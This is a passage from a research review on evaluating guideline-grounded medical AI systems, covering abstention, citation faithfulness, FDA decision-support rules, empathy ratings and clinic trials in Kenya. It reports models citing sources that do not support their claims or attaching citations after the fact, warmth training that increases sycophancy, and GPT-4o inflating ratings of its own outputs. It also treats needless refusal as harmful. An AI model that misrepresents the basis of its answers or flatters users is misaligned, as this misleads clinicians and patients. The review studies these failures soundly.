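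Declining to answer can also cause harm. In the NOHARM benchmark, a control that always recommended doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses c points, a penalty of d points for declining lowers the threshold for answering to (c − d) / (1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points for an error and 1 for declining, the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. In an emergency, waiting may be harmful enough to justify acting on a fairly uncertain diagnosis.

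MIRA was also cautious in a separate test of whether to admit patients with a clot in the lungs. It admitted all 20 who needed it, but also 6 of the 20 who could have gone home. Missing none of the dangerous cases is probably worth some unnecessary admissions, but a score that counts only missed cases would not penalize them.

Researchers should also include questions that the guideline cannot answer, because otherwise declining to answer always looks like a failure. A bare refusal deserves less credit than a reply that identifies what is missing and where to look, or tells a patient with urgent symptoms to seek help immediately. An agent can also report its confidence alongside an answer. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, which adapts MIRA's framework, examines this approach.

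Many systems decline to answer when the search finds nothing relevant. That rule would not protect the man with the torn aorta, because his symptoms match the heart attack guideline well. The system would need to detect that the diagnosis was uncertain and request the blood pressure in both arms, or a scan, before recommending treatment.

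## Does quoting the guideline make an answer explainable?

An answer could quote the heart attack guideline word for word and still endanger the man with the torn aorta. A quotation gives the reader something to check, but it does not show that the guideline supports the advice or that the model relied on the guideline. Studies use "explainable" to mean several properties, and an answer can have some without the others.

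### Four meanings of "explainable"

| What the study checks | How researchers measure it | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The answer names a source | Count the answers that contain a citation | The model may have invented the source |
| The source exists and the system retrieved it | Open the link, or compare the citation with the search log | The source may not support the claim |
| The source supports the claim | A clinician or a language model compares the two | The model may have written the claim from memory and added the citation afterwards |
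| The source led the model to the claim | Change the documents and see whether the answer or the citation changes | The advice may still be wrong for this patient |

Suppose a system gives this answer to the question about tongue cancer:

> Doctors shall perform a chest CT in every patient with oral cancer (German oral cavity cancer guideline, 2021, recommendation 6.13, grade A).

The answer cites recommendation 6.13, which the search did return. But that recommendation covers only stages III and IV, so it does not support a scan for every patient. The mistake is easy to overlook because the cited number, year and grade are all correct.

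Adding "with stage III or IV disease" would correct the answer, but a reader still could not tell whether the model took the advice from the guideline or wrote it from its training and attached a citation that happened to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it.

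*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, adds the question of whether the source is adequate for the user's situation and for what they intend to do. The heart attack guideline is not adequate for the man with the torn aorta, however faithfully the system cites it.

### Scores that reward visible citations

Counting citations favours a system built to print them, as the explainability scores in the brain-injury study did. Language models often leave out references unless the user requests them, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on patient information. A rating for visible citations therefore partly measures the instructions each system received.

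Such a rating can also rank the less accurate system first. *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations for Anterior Cruciate Ligament* compared the two models' answers about ligament injuries and torn knee cartilage with American orthopaedic guidelines. It found that 82% of ChatGPT's answers agreed with the guidelines, compared with 73% of Gemini's. ChatGPT cited no sources, while Gemini cited sources that did not always support its statements.

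Many products now cite sources by default, so citations alone no longer distinguish them much. *Sources of Truth* (2026) examined 1,140 answers to mental health questions. ChatGPT gave no source in 14.5% of its answers, Google's AI Overview in 7.1% and Perplexity in 0.3%.

A fairer comparison would ask both systems for sources and then check whether the sources support the claims. The grounded system would probably still do better, because a model without search often cannot identify the source of its claims. In CPGBench, for example, GPT-5 named the right guideline less than a third of the time. A better result in this fairer comparison would reflect a real advantage for the reader rather than a difference in prompts.

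### Do the sources support the claims?

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, used a program called SourceCheckup to test seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one.

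An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), explains the method. GPT-4 wrote each question from a web page from the Mayo Clinic, the medical reference UpToDate or a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. A program split each answer into separate statements and downloaded the pages the answer cited. GPT-4 then judged whether any of those pages supported each statement. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three doctors on 88% of 284 statement-source pairs.

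This method is lenient because it counts a statement as supported if any cited page contains the information, even when the footnote next to the statement leads to the wrong page. An unsupported statement may still be true, so the 30% is not an error rate, but a clinician can't use the citation to verify the statement.

The unsupported statements were probably concentrated in certain answers. A sample of 72 answers from the earlier version averaged between four and five statements each. If each statement had an independent 70% chance of being supported, only about one answer in five would be fully supported, but slightly more than half of GPT-4o's answers were.

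Newer models still have this problem. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved biomedical research questions and checked every cited source that really existed:

| Model | Existing sources cited | Support the claim | Partly support it | Do not support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
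| All three | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% |

The figures for GLM-5.1 are unreliable because so few of its citations led to a real source. The results also depend on the automated judge: the overall share of unsupportive sources was 15.9% with the first judge and 10.6% with a second. Sources are harder to find for unsolved research questions than for a question about chest CT, so these rates are probably worse than a guideline system's.

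Partial support was the most common result, and the chest CT answer above has the same fault. This fault is harder to spot than an invented source because the cited document is on the right subject. *OpenBioRQ* also found no detectable link between an unsupportive citation and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded, so readers can't judge a citation by the rest of the answer.

Researchers who check citations by hand find that a cited source may not exist, or may exist but not support the claim. In *Prompt matters*, a test of chatbots on Peyronie's disease (a curvature of the penis caused by scar tissue), two reviewers followed every citation. Some led to a real source that lacked the cited information. The reviewers also had a category for links to a source that contained the information but was not the one named.

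An answer can quote its sources accurately and still make claims that no individual source directly supports. *Evidotes* (2026) describes a tool that adds scientific evidence to health posts on Reddit. Of its 621 quotations, 96.7% matched the cited source or closely paraphrased it. A doctor reviewed 50 claims with accurate quotations and judged 43 to be directly supported by the individual sources. Five of the other seven combined information from several sources. Such claims may be reasonable, but readers cannot confirm them from any single quotation.

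None of these audits tested a system restricted to one guideline. Such a system should do better because it has fewer irrelevant documents to cite. Groundedness scores can't confirm this, because they only show that the search returned the cited passage. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes a more thorough method, which is to check each claim separately. The paper argues that retrieval alone leaves individual facts hard to trace, especially in answers to complex questions.

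### Does the citation show how the model reached its answer?

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the idea that a cited document influenced the statement as an unverified assumption. Wallat and colleagues tested it on Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents and cite them:

1. The model answered general-knowledge questions from five Wikipedia passages, with citations.
2. The researchers copied a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of another passage.
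3. They asked the question again and recorded which passage the model cited for the same statement.

A bare phrase is not evidence, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore it. The model cited the passage containing the phrase 57% of the time when that passage was relevant and had not been cited before, and 12% of the time when it was unrelated. Both figures cover only the 63% to 70% of answers in which the original statement reappeared, so the 57% would be roughly 36% to 40% of all answers.

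In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and counted all the answers. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

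The citation followed the planted words for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The two studies used different models, phrases and ways of counting, so it is unclear why Command R+ did so much worse. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and the study was large enough to detect an improvement of about seven percentage points. This is unsurprising, because a wrong citation did not reduce the reward for a correct answer.

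These tests show that citations can follow matching words, but not where the answer came from. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may be obeying the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted passage now contains those words. Neither study used medical guidelines or a leading current model.

Medical tests suggest that whether a quoted guideline explains an answer depends on the kind of claim. In the test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o's answers without retrieval already contained about two-thirds of the facts for which it later cited the right passage. But a model can rarely give the correct letter grade of a German recommendation without the guideline, and GPT-4 often changed its advice on hepatitis B when it received the new WHO document. A citation is therefore most believable as an explanation for claims the model is unlikely to have learned, such as a grade, a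 recent change or a local hospital rule.

Even a faithful citation does not explain why the system applied a recommendation to a particular patient. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2025), in *Clean & Clear*, tested an early chatbot that returned lines from UCLH guidelines verbatim. The doctors who tried it found the lines insufficient and wanted to know why they had been selected. The researchers then used a related model, trained to reason step by step, to explain the selections. Two doctors rated 18 of these explanations and found 13 very good, 4 with minor flaws and 1 with a major flaw. But a different model had selected the lines, so the explanations could justify a selection without showing how it was made.

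A correct answer can also come with a flawed explanation. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, asked GPT-4o to detect heart attacks in images of ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and explain its decisions. Two specialists reviewed 40 explanations, half for correct decisions. Only two explanations were fully correct, so at least 18 of the 20 correct decisions had a flawed explanation. GPT-4o is an old model and this task involved images, not guidelines, but the result is a good reason to score explanations separately from answers.

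Faithfulness matters little to a clinician who has confirmed that the source supports the advice and fits the patient. It matters more to a hospital that wants to know whether the system's answers will change when the guideline changes. It also matters when guidelines disagree, because a model could produce an answer from its training and then cite only the guideline that supports it.

### Do citations help clinicians catch errors?

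In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, doctors said that checking the references in a model's output gave them a sense of security. One used Perplexity because it lists its sources. Doctors also relied on their own knowledge, rereading and gut feeling. Interviews can't show how many errors doctors catch, only what they believe about their checking.

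OpenEvidence's lead over the general models on accuracy grew when physicians could see the citations, so citations may affect how physicians judge accuracy. Some physicians may have used the citations to verify claims, while others may have trusted an answer because its references looked good. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations or rule out an effect from a recognisable citation style.

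To measure error detection, researchers would have to insert known errors into some answers and randomly assign clinicians to see the answers with or without citations. They would then count the errors clinicians accepted and the correct answers they rejected. If citations only raise trust, clinicians who see them would accept more wrong answers as well as more correct ones. The test should include wrong answers citing a real source that partly supports them, because an invented source is much easier to catch.

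### Why a named, dated recommendation is still useful

A precise citation makes an answer quicker to check. A clinician who sees "recommendation 6.13, 2021 version" can look it up, see that it applies only to stages III and IV, and find out whether there is a newer version. If the answer mentions only "current guidelines", the clinician has to find the document first.

In the test of the UCLH chatbot, doctors took an average of 90 seconds to find the answers to three questions by hand, or about 30 seconds per question, including the time to find the guideline on the hospital's intranet. That is realistic for an important decision, but these guidelines averaged only 950 words. Finding one sentence in the 156-page oral cancer guideline would take much longer without a recommendation number.

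Clinicians cannot tell what an answer left out by checking its citations. If the search missed an important recommendation, the answer will not cite it.

### When the FDA treats such software as a medical device

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check the basis of a recommendation also affects regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

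- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

To support independent review, the FDA recommends that developers identify the software's sources, such as guidelines "with the date or version", and describe in plain language how it works and how they validated it. The software should also show how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria and flag missing information. For the chest CT, it would have to show the patient's cancer stage next to the stages that the recommendation covers. Printing long passages is not enough, and the FDA warns against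 overloading the user with information.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, includes the FDA's examples of software that passes or fails this condition:

| Software | What the clinician can see | Independent review possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease | The guidelines, how the patient matches their criteria, and any missing data | Yes |
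| Ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies | Neither the full studies nor which ones best match the patient | No |
| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases | Neither the exact inputs nor the main variables behind the recommendation | No |

The kidney example is close to a guideline-grounded system, so a well-designed system of this kind could qualify. The mammogram example shows that the FDA is also interested in what influenced a recommendation. A language model's citation is weak evidence of what influenced its recommendation if the model may have added the citation afterwards.

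Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify, however good its citations, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review them. The FDA also expects people under time pressure to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, a tendency known as automation bias. A tool that told an emergency doctor how to treat the man with chest pain would therefore be a device. The FDA has not clarified which decisions count as time-critical, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

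Software that gives recommendations to patients also meets the definition of a device, although the FDA does not enforce its requirements for every such product. The same chatbot could therefore be exempt when a surgeon uses it to look up the chest CT recommendation but count as a device when its maker offers it to the patient.

The guidance is not legally binding, and developers may make independent review possible in other ways. It focuses on what the software enables clinicians to do, so a product could meet the condition even if busy clinicians rarely open the sources. The FDA does say that developers may need to test usability in some cases.

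## Does guideline grounding make answers more empathetic?

There is little evidence that guideline text makes answers more empathetic. The grounded system scored higher on empathy in the brain-injury study (2.63 against 1.08 out of 3), but this may have had other causes. Chatbots often get higher empathy ratings than clinicians without any guideline text, so high ratings do not depend on it. Training a model to sound warmer may make it less accurate, although researchers disagree about the cause.

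### What an empathy score measures

An empathy score is a reader's opinion of the wording. It does not show that the writer felt any concern or that the answer helped a patient. Most studies ask for a single rating, which can mix several qualities. Suppose a patient with tongue cancer writes that she is dreading her chest CT. An answer could include any of these sentences:

- "Waiting for a scan like this can be frightening." This recognises her feeling.
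- "I'm so sorry you are going through this." This responds to it.
- "Ask the clinic who will call you with the result, and when." This gives practical help.

Raters might score the same answer differently depending on whether they count practical help as empathy. *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels) from affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Practical help fits neither category. But on the scale used in *MedBot vs RealDoc* (Weber, Noll and colleagues, 2025), a top score requires "active support for patient concerns", which practical advice could satisfy.

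Rating aspects of empathy separately is more informative than giving one overall rating. *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (2025) reports a test with 28 participants that scored a chatbot's emotional reactions, its understanding of the user's experience and its help in exploring unexpressed feelings. One participant complained that a version of the chatbot "just agreed without offering much insight", a fault that a single rating for friendliness could miss.

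### Four explanations for a higher score

A grounded system might score higher for empathy because its answers are longer. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026), a review of 15 studies, includes a comparison on breast reconstruction in which ChatGPT's full answers scored higher than those of the surgical staff. Its brief answers did not differ significantly from theirs (p = 0.125), though the study may have been too small to detect a difference. But answers don't have to be longer to seem warmer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), models were trained to sound warmer, and people rated their answers as warmer even though they were shorter on average (734 characters against 877).

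Advice to consult a doctor may also have affected the empathy ratings. The grounded system in the brain-injury study apologized and gave this advice when it found nothing relevant in its document. A rater might see that as concern for the patient or as a brush-off.

The instructions in the prompt may matter more than either. *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) tested an "empathy prompt" that asked for simple vocabulary and short sentences but did not mention feelings. With this prompt, patients' average rating of GPT-5's emotional tone rose from 2.3 to 3.8 out of 5 on questions from US government health websites. A grounded system whose prompt asks for clear explanations could therefore be rated as more empathetic even if the guideline had no effect.

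Finally, the guideline text itself could make answers more empathetic, as it might contain advice on talking to patients or let the model replace a vague answer with specific help. But it could also make the language harder to follow. Wang and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models With AI Agents for Chronic Gastritis Management*, gave a Qwen model access to 18 Chinese guidelines and related articles, plus web search. Its answers to patients' questions had more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences with these sources than without them.

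### A test that could separate them

To isolate the effect of the guideline, researchers would need four versions of the same model:

| | Without guideline | With guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral instructions | A | B |
| Instructions to be supportive | C | D |

All four versions would have the same target length and the same rule about when to recommend a doctor. Software would remove the citations, and patients would rate the answers without knowing which version produced them. The effect of the guideline would be B − A under neutral instructions and D − C under supportive ones. The effect of the tone instruction alone would be C − A. A fifth version, with an unrelated medical text as long as the guideline, would show whether any added document has the same effect.

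Published studies that compare the empathy of the same model's answers with and without guidelines are hard to find, though a few come close. Wang and Ye ran the same models with and without retrieval, but their five experts rated accuracy, completeness, clarity, relevance and continuity, not empathy. Their system also searched the web, so even if they had measured empathy, they could not have attributed a difference to the guidelines alone.

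*ESCRAG-R1* (2026) measured the quality of emotional support. Retrieval raised a model's average score from 8.35 to 8.44. However, the system retrieved examples of counselling, which show how to respond to a distressed person. Clinical guidelines mostly do not show this, so retrieving them may not produce even this small gain.

Weber and colleagues' study of rare lung diseases compared physicians with a custom GPT-4 chatbot that searched documents from Orphanet, a rare-disease database, though the study is often read as a test of plain GPT-4. Four physicians, who did not know that AI was involved, rated answers to 103 questions that patients and others had sent to an expert forum.

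| | Empathy (1–5) | Correctness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with Orphanet documents | 3.57 | 4.24 |
| Physicians | 2.98 | 3.70 |
| BioMistral 7B, trained on the same documents | 2.84 | 3.25 |

GPT-4 scored higher on both measures, but Weber and colleagues did not test it without the documents. BioMistral, a small medical model, was trained on the same material, and its empathy score was no better than the physicians'. The documents alone therefore do not guarantee a high score. BioMistral also wrote weaker German, the language of most of the questions.

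The physicians were at a disadvantage too. To hide who had written each answer, the researchers removed names, titles and apologies for late replies from the physicians' answers. This may have removed some of the courtesy that raters look for. The models' answers were also often longer.

### How chatbots compare with clinicians

High empathy ratings for chatbots go back to a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, which compared physicians' answers to 195 online forum questions with answers ChatGPT gave without a guideline. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' answers. The physicians were answering strangers online, so their ratings are weak evidence of how they treat their own patients.

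Later studies mostly agree. In 13 of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the clinicians. Pooling the 13 studies with suitable data gave a standardised mean difference of 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), which is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. At that difference, a randomly chosen chatbot answer has about a 73% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen clinician's answer.

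The individual results behind that average varied widely, from 2.08 in favour of the chatbot, for replies to patient complaints, to 0.99 in favour of dermatologists. Empathy scores also differed between models. In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, a study of questions about autism, ChatGPT averaged 3.64 out of 5 for empathy, while the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot scored 3.11, about the same as the physicians (3.13).

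The size of the advantage may also depend on the rating scale. Only one of the 15 studies used a validated questionnaire, the ten-item CARE scale. It found that ChatGPT scored just 1.38 points higher on a scale from 10 to 50, a standardised difference of 0.15. This is a reason to doubt that the pooled figure would hold for a full measure of empathy. However, the study used only four patient emails and the older GPT-3.5, so it does not prove that better scales would remove the advantage.

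All the studies in the review judged written text, and only two had clinicians who were replying to their own patients and could see those patients' records. The results are relevant to a hospital that wants help with written messages, but they provide little evidence about consultations in which a doctor can see the patient's distress.

### Patients and clinicians as raters

Clinicians rate empathy in many studies, though patients are the people the answers are for. Howcroft and colleagues' review includes three studies that report both views:

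| Subject | Clinicians' ratings | Patients' or lay people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | Chatbot higher (p = 0.007) | Chatbot higher (p < 0.001) |
| Lupus, answers in Chinese | Chatbot higher by 0.48 (p < 0.001) | Chatbot higher by 0.18 (p = 0.249) |
| Lupus, answers in English | Chatbot higher by 0.13 (p = 0.80) | Chatbot higher by 1.32 (p < 0.001) |
| Skin disease | Dermatologists higher (p = 0.001) | Dermatologists higher (p = 0.09) |

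Patients and clinicians usually agree on whether they prefer the chatbot or the physicians, but neither group consistently rates the chatbot higher than the other does, and in the lupus results this reverses between languages. A clinician's rating is therefore an unreliable substitute for a patient's. Patients can strongly prefer a chatbot's tone. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, 64 patients rated ChatGPT's empathy at 4.18 out of 5 on average and the physicians' at 2.70.

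Patient raters in these studies usually judged answers to someone else's question. Someone just diagnosed may react differently from someone who reads the same reply in a survey. Knowing the source may also change the reaction. Howcroft and colleagues cite an experiment on emotional-support chats in which AI-assisted replies lost their empathy advantage once users learned that AI had helped write them.

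### Uneven empathy and self-rating

Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 write speeches delivering a diagnosis to 156 imaginary patients who differed in age, sex, education, region of origin and disease. Both models then rated all the speeches for empathy on a scale from 1 to 3. Cognitive empathy scores stayed between 2.8 and 3.0. Affective empathy scores varied by disease, from roughly 1.6–2.3 for chronic heart disease to 2.2–3.0 for Alzheimer's disease. Affective scores were also lower for patients with a medical degree than for those with a high-school education.

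Some of this variation is reasonable, because an incurable disease calls for more sympathy than a manageable one. A cooler tone for patients who are doctors is harder to justify. The imaginary patients never spoke, so the test measured how the models' answers expressed sympathy, not whether the models could detect distress.

The automated ratings were also unreliable. GPT-4o rated its own speeches as significantly more empathetic than four human raters did, while Claude's ratings of those speeches did not differ significantly from the human ones. Claude marked its own speeches down. The human raters, all members of the research team, found less affective empathy in speeches to African women than in those to European women (p = 0.029). Neither model's ratings showed this difference, which comes from a small sample and needs confirmation. In the study of eye questions, an automated judge agreed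 well with doctors on empathy, but these results show that such agreement does not hold for every judge and task.

### Does warmth cost accuracy?

Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models, including GPT-4o, on 1,617 conversations whose replies they had rewritten to sound warmer without changing the content. The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical exam questions and 7.4 points higher on average across four tests. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief (sycophancy).

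The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with "cold", concise replies, to check whether any training would reduce accuracy. Those models stayed about as accurate or improved.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this conclusion. They used a larger set of similar conversations and, as a control that Ibrahim and colleagues lacked, also trained on the original replies with no change of tone. The table shows accuracy on medical exam questions.

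| Model | Before training | After original replies | After warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 58% | 59% |

Training on warm replies lowered the medical scores hardly more than training on the original replies. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the mismatch between casual conversations and exam questions. When they trained the models on material closer to the tests, warm replies changed these scores by no more than two points.

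This objection is strong for small models but not conclusive for large ones. Small models lose knowledge more easily during training, and the warm version of Llama 8B was the only model in Ibrahim and colleagues' study that also did worse on a general multiple-choice test. Shi and colleagues scored the medical questions as multiple choice too, so they may have missed errors that appear when a model writes freely to an upset user. A better test would run their control on GPT-4o or a newer model, using open-ended questions.

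*Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) reports that an automated judge preferred medical models first trained on comforting replies, for both knowledge and comfort. But it judged knowledge by picking the answer that seemed more knowledgeable, rather than by checking the facts.

Most developers of guideline-grounded systems would set the tone with a prompt instead of training. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm prompts also reduced accuracy, though less and not as consistently. In Barone and colleagues' study, the effect depends on how one measures it. They concluded that the empathy prompt preserved the content, because the answers remained about as similar to the physicians' answers as before. Their measure compares overall meaning and can miss a wrong dose. The medical experts' ratings on real online consultations were less reassuring:

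| Model | Experts' accuracy rating, without → with the prompt | Patients' tone rating, without → with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0 → 1.5 | 4.70 → 4.80 |
| GPT-5 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 4.75 → 4.88 |
| Mixtral | 3.0 → 2.0 | 4.25 → 4.35 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 2.5 → 1.5 | 4.15 → 4.50 |

Every model's accuracy rating fell by at least a point, while patients liked its tone slightly more. The size of the drop is very uncertain, because the published spreads look as if they came from only two ratings per model, and another spread in the same results is impossible on a five-point scale. Still, the ratings contradict the claim that only the style changed.

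Retrieval might protect a warm model from some errors by giving it the correct recommendation, but none of these experiments tested that. The model could still soften "shall" to "may want to consider" because it sounds kinder, which would give the patient weaker advice than the guideline does. Developers who add a final step to make answers friendlier should therefore check the rewritten text against the guideline, not just the draft.

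## What happens when clinicians and patients use these systems?

A correct answer helps a patient only if someone asks the right question and acts on the answer. Most tests cover neither step, because the researchers write the question, include the relevant facts and score the reply. In practice, a doctor may ask whether a patient with tongue cancer needs a chest CT and forget to mention the stage. The doctor may also ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Studies with real users suggest that these problems can matter as much as the model's medical knowledge. Only a few of these studies involved guideline text, and none tested its effect separately.

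### Hospital doctors and the UCLH chatbot

Ive and colleagues tested their UCLH chatbot, which quotes guidelines verbatim, with seven doctors who had one to four years of experience. Each doctor asked it fixed questions about two guidelines, such as which blood tests to request for pericarditis (inflammation around the heart). For a third guideline, they read a short patient case and asked their own questions. They rated each answer against what they had found in the guideline themselves.

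| Doctors' rating | Fixed questions (39 answers) | Own questions (16 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Very relevant | 84.6% | 43.8% |
| Relevant | 15.4% | 50.0% |
| Irrelevant | 0% | 6.3% |
| Satisfactory completeness | 82.1% | 68.8% |

The chatbot did worse when doctors asked their own questions than when it was given prepared ones. Ive and colleagues blame this partly on how the doctors phrased their questions and recommend training. Some of the doctors' questions also had no answer in the guideline, which may have contributed. Either way, the prepared questions made the chatbot look more useful than it was, although 16 answers are too few to tell by how much.

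Doctors took an average of 34 seconds to get answers to three fixed questions from the chatbot, compared with 90 seconds when they searched by hand. The real saving is probably smaller, because the 34 seconds cover typing and the chatbot's response but apparently not reading the answer. In a separate automated test, only 43% of the lines the chatbot returned were relevant. The doctors had also just looked up the same answers by hand. The study did not measure whether the chatbot improved their decisions or compare it with an ungrounded one.

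### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult runs automatically in the electronic records of Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Whenever a clinical officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o reviews the notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician still makes the decision. Clinicians had to click a button to use an earlier version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

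The tool is given a summary of the relevant guidelines in its prompt rather than searching for them. The prompt also includes information about Penda's clinics and examples of each signal. One user asked for better coverage of Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, heart attacks and hypertensive emergencies, so the summary probably had gaps.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers the main seven weeks of the study. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the published reductions.

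| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

These reductions are useful, but half of the visits with the tool still had a treatment error. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement usually makes a real difference look smaller, so it does not explain the reductions.

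A bigger concern is that the physicians judged errors from the notes alone. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their median note was about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. The physicians could have counted an error when a clinician examined a patient properly but did not write it down. This may be why errors in history and examination fell the most. Longer notes are less likely to explain why the physicians also found fewer wrong prescriptions. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

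The benefit depended heavily on whether clinicians acted on the warnings. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red signal still active, both among clinicians who could see the signals and among those who could not. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with a red signal fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

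One infant died after coming in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced several red warnings that recommended oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. This was early in the rollout, when warnings did not always appear, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it (p = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients seek care elsewhere may also be a poor measure of a visit's quality. Those who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to do so than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had expected a prescription.

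### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether AI Consult improves patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and analysed 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and harm or errors such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing the patient's group.

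Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval: 45% lower to 8% higher). The raw failure rate was higher with the tool but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the AI Consult patients but only 9% of the control patients. This imbalance makes the raw comparison misleading if failure rates differ between clinics.

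The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. Measuring a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would require more than 100,000 patients.

Even an important diagnosis may not affect whether treatment fails within two weeks. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. Njeri, the clinical officer, credits AI Consult with helping her find a possible heart defect she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed it. If she had sent the child home, the defect might not have caused a treatment failure in that time. A single case cannot show how often this happens.

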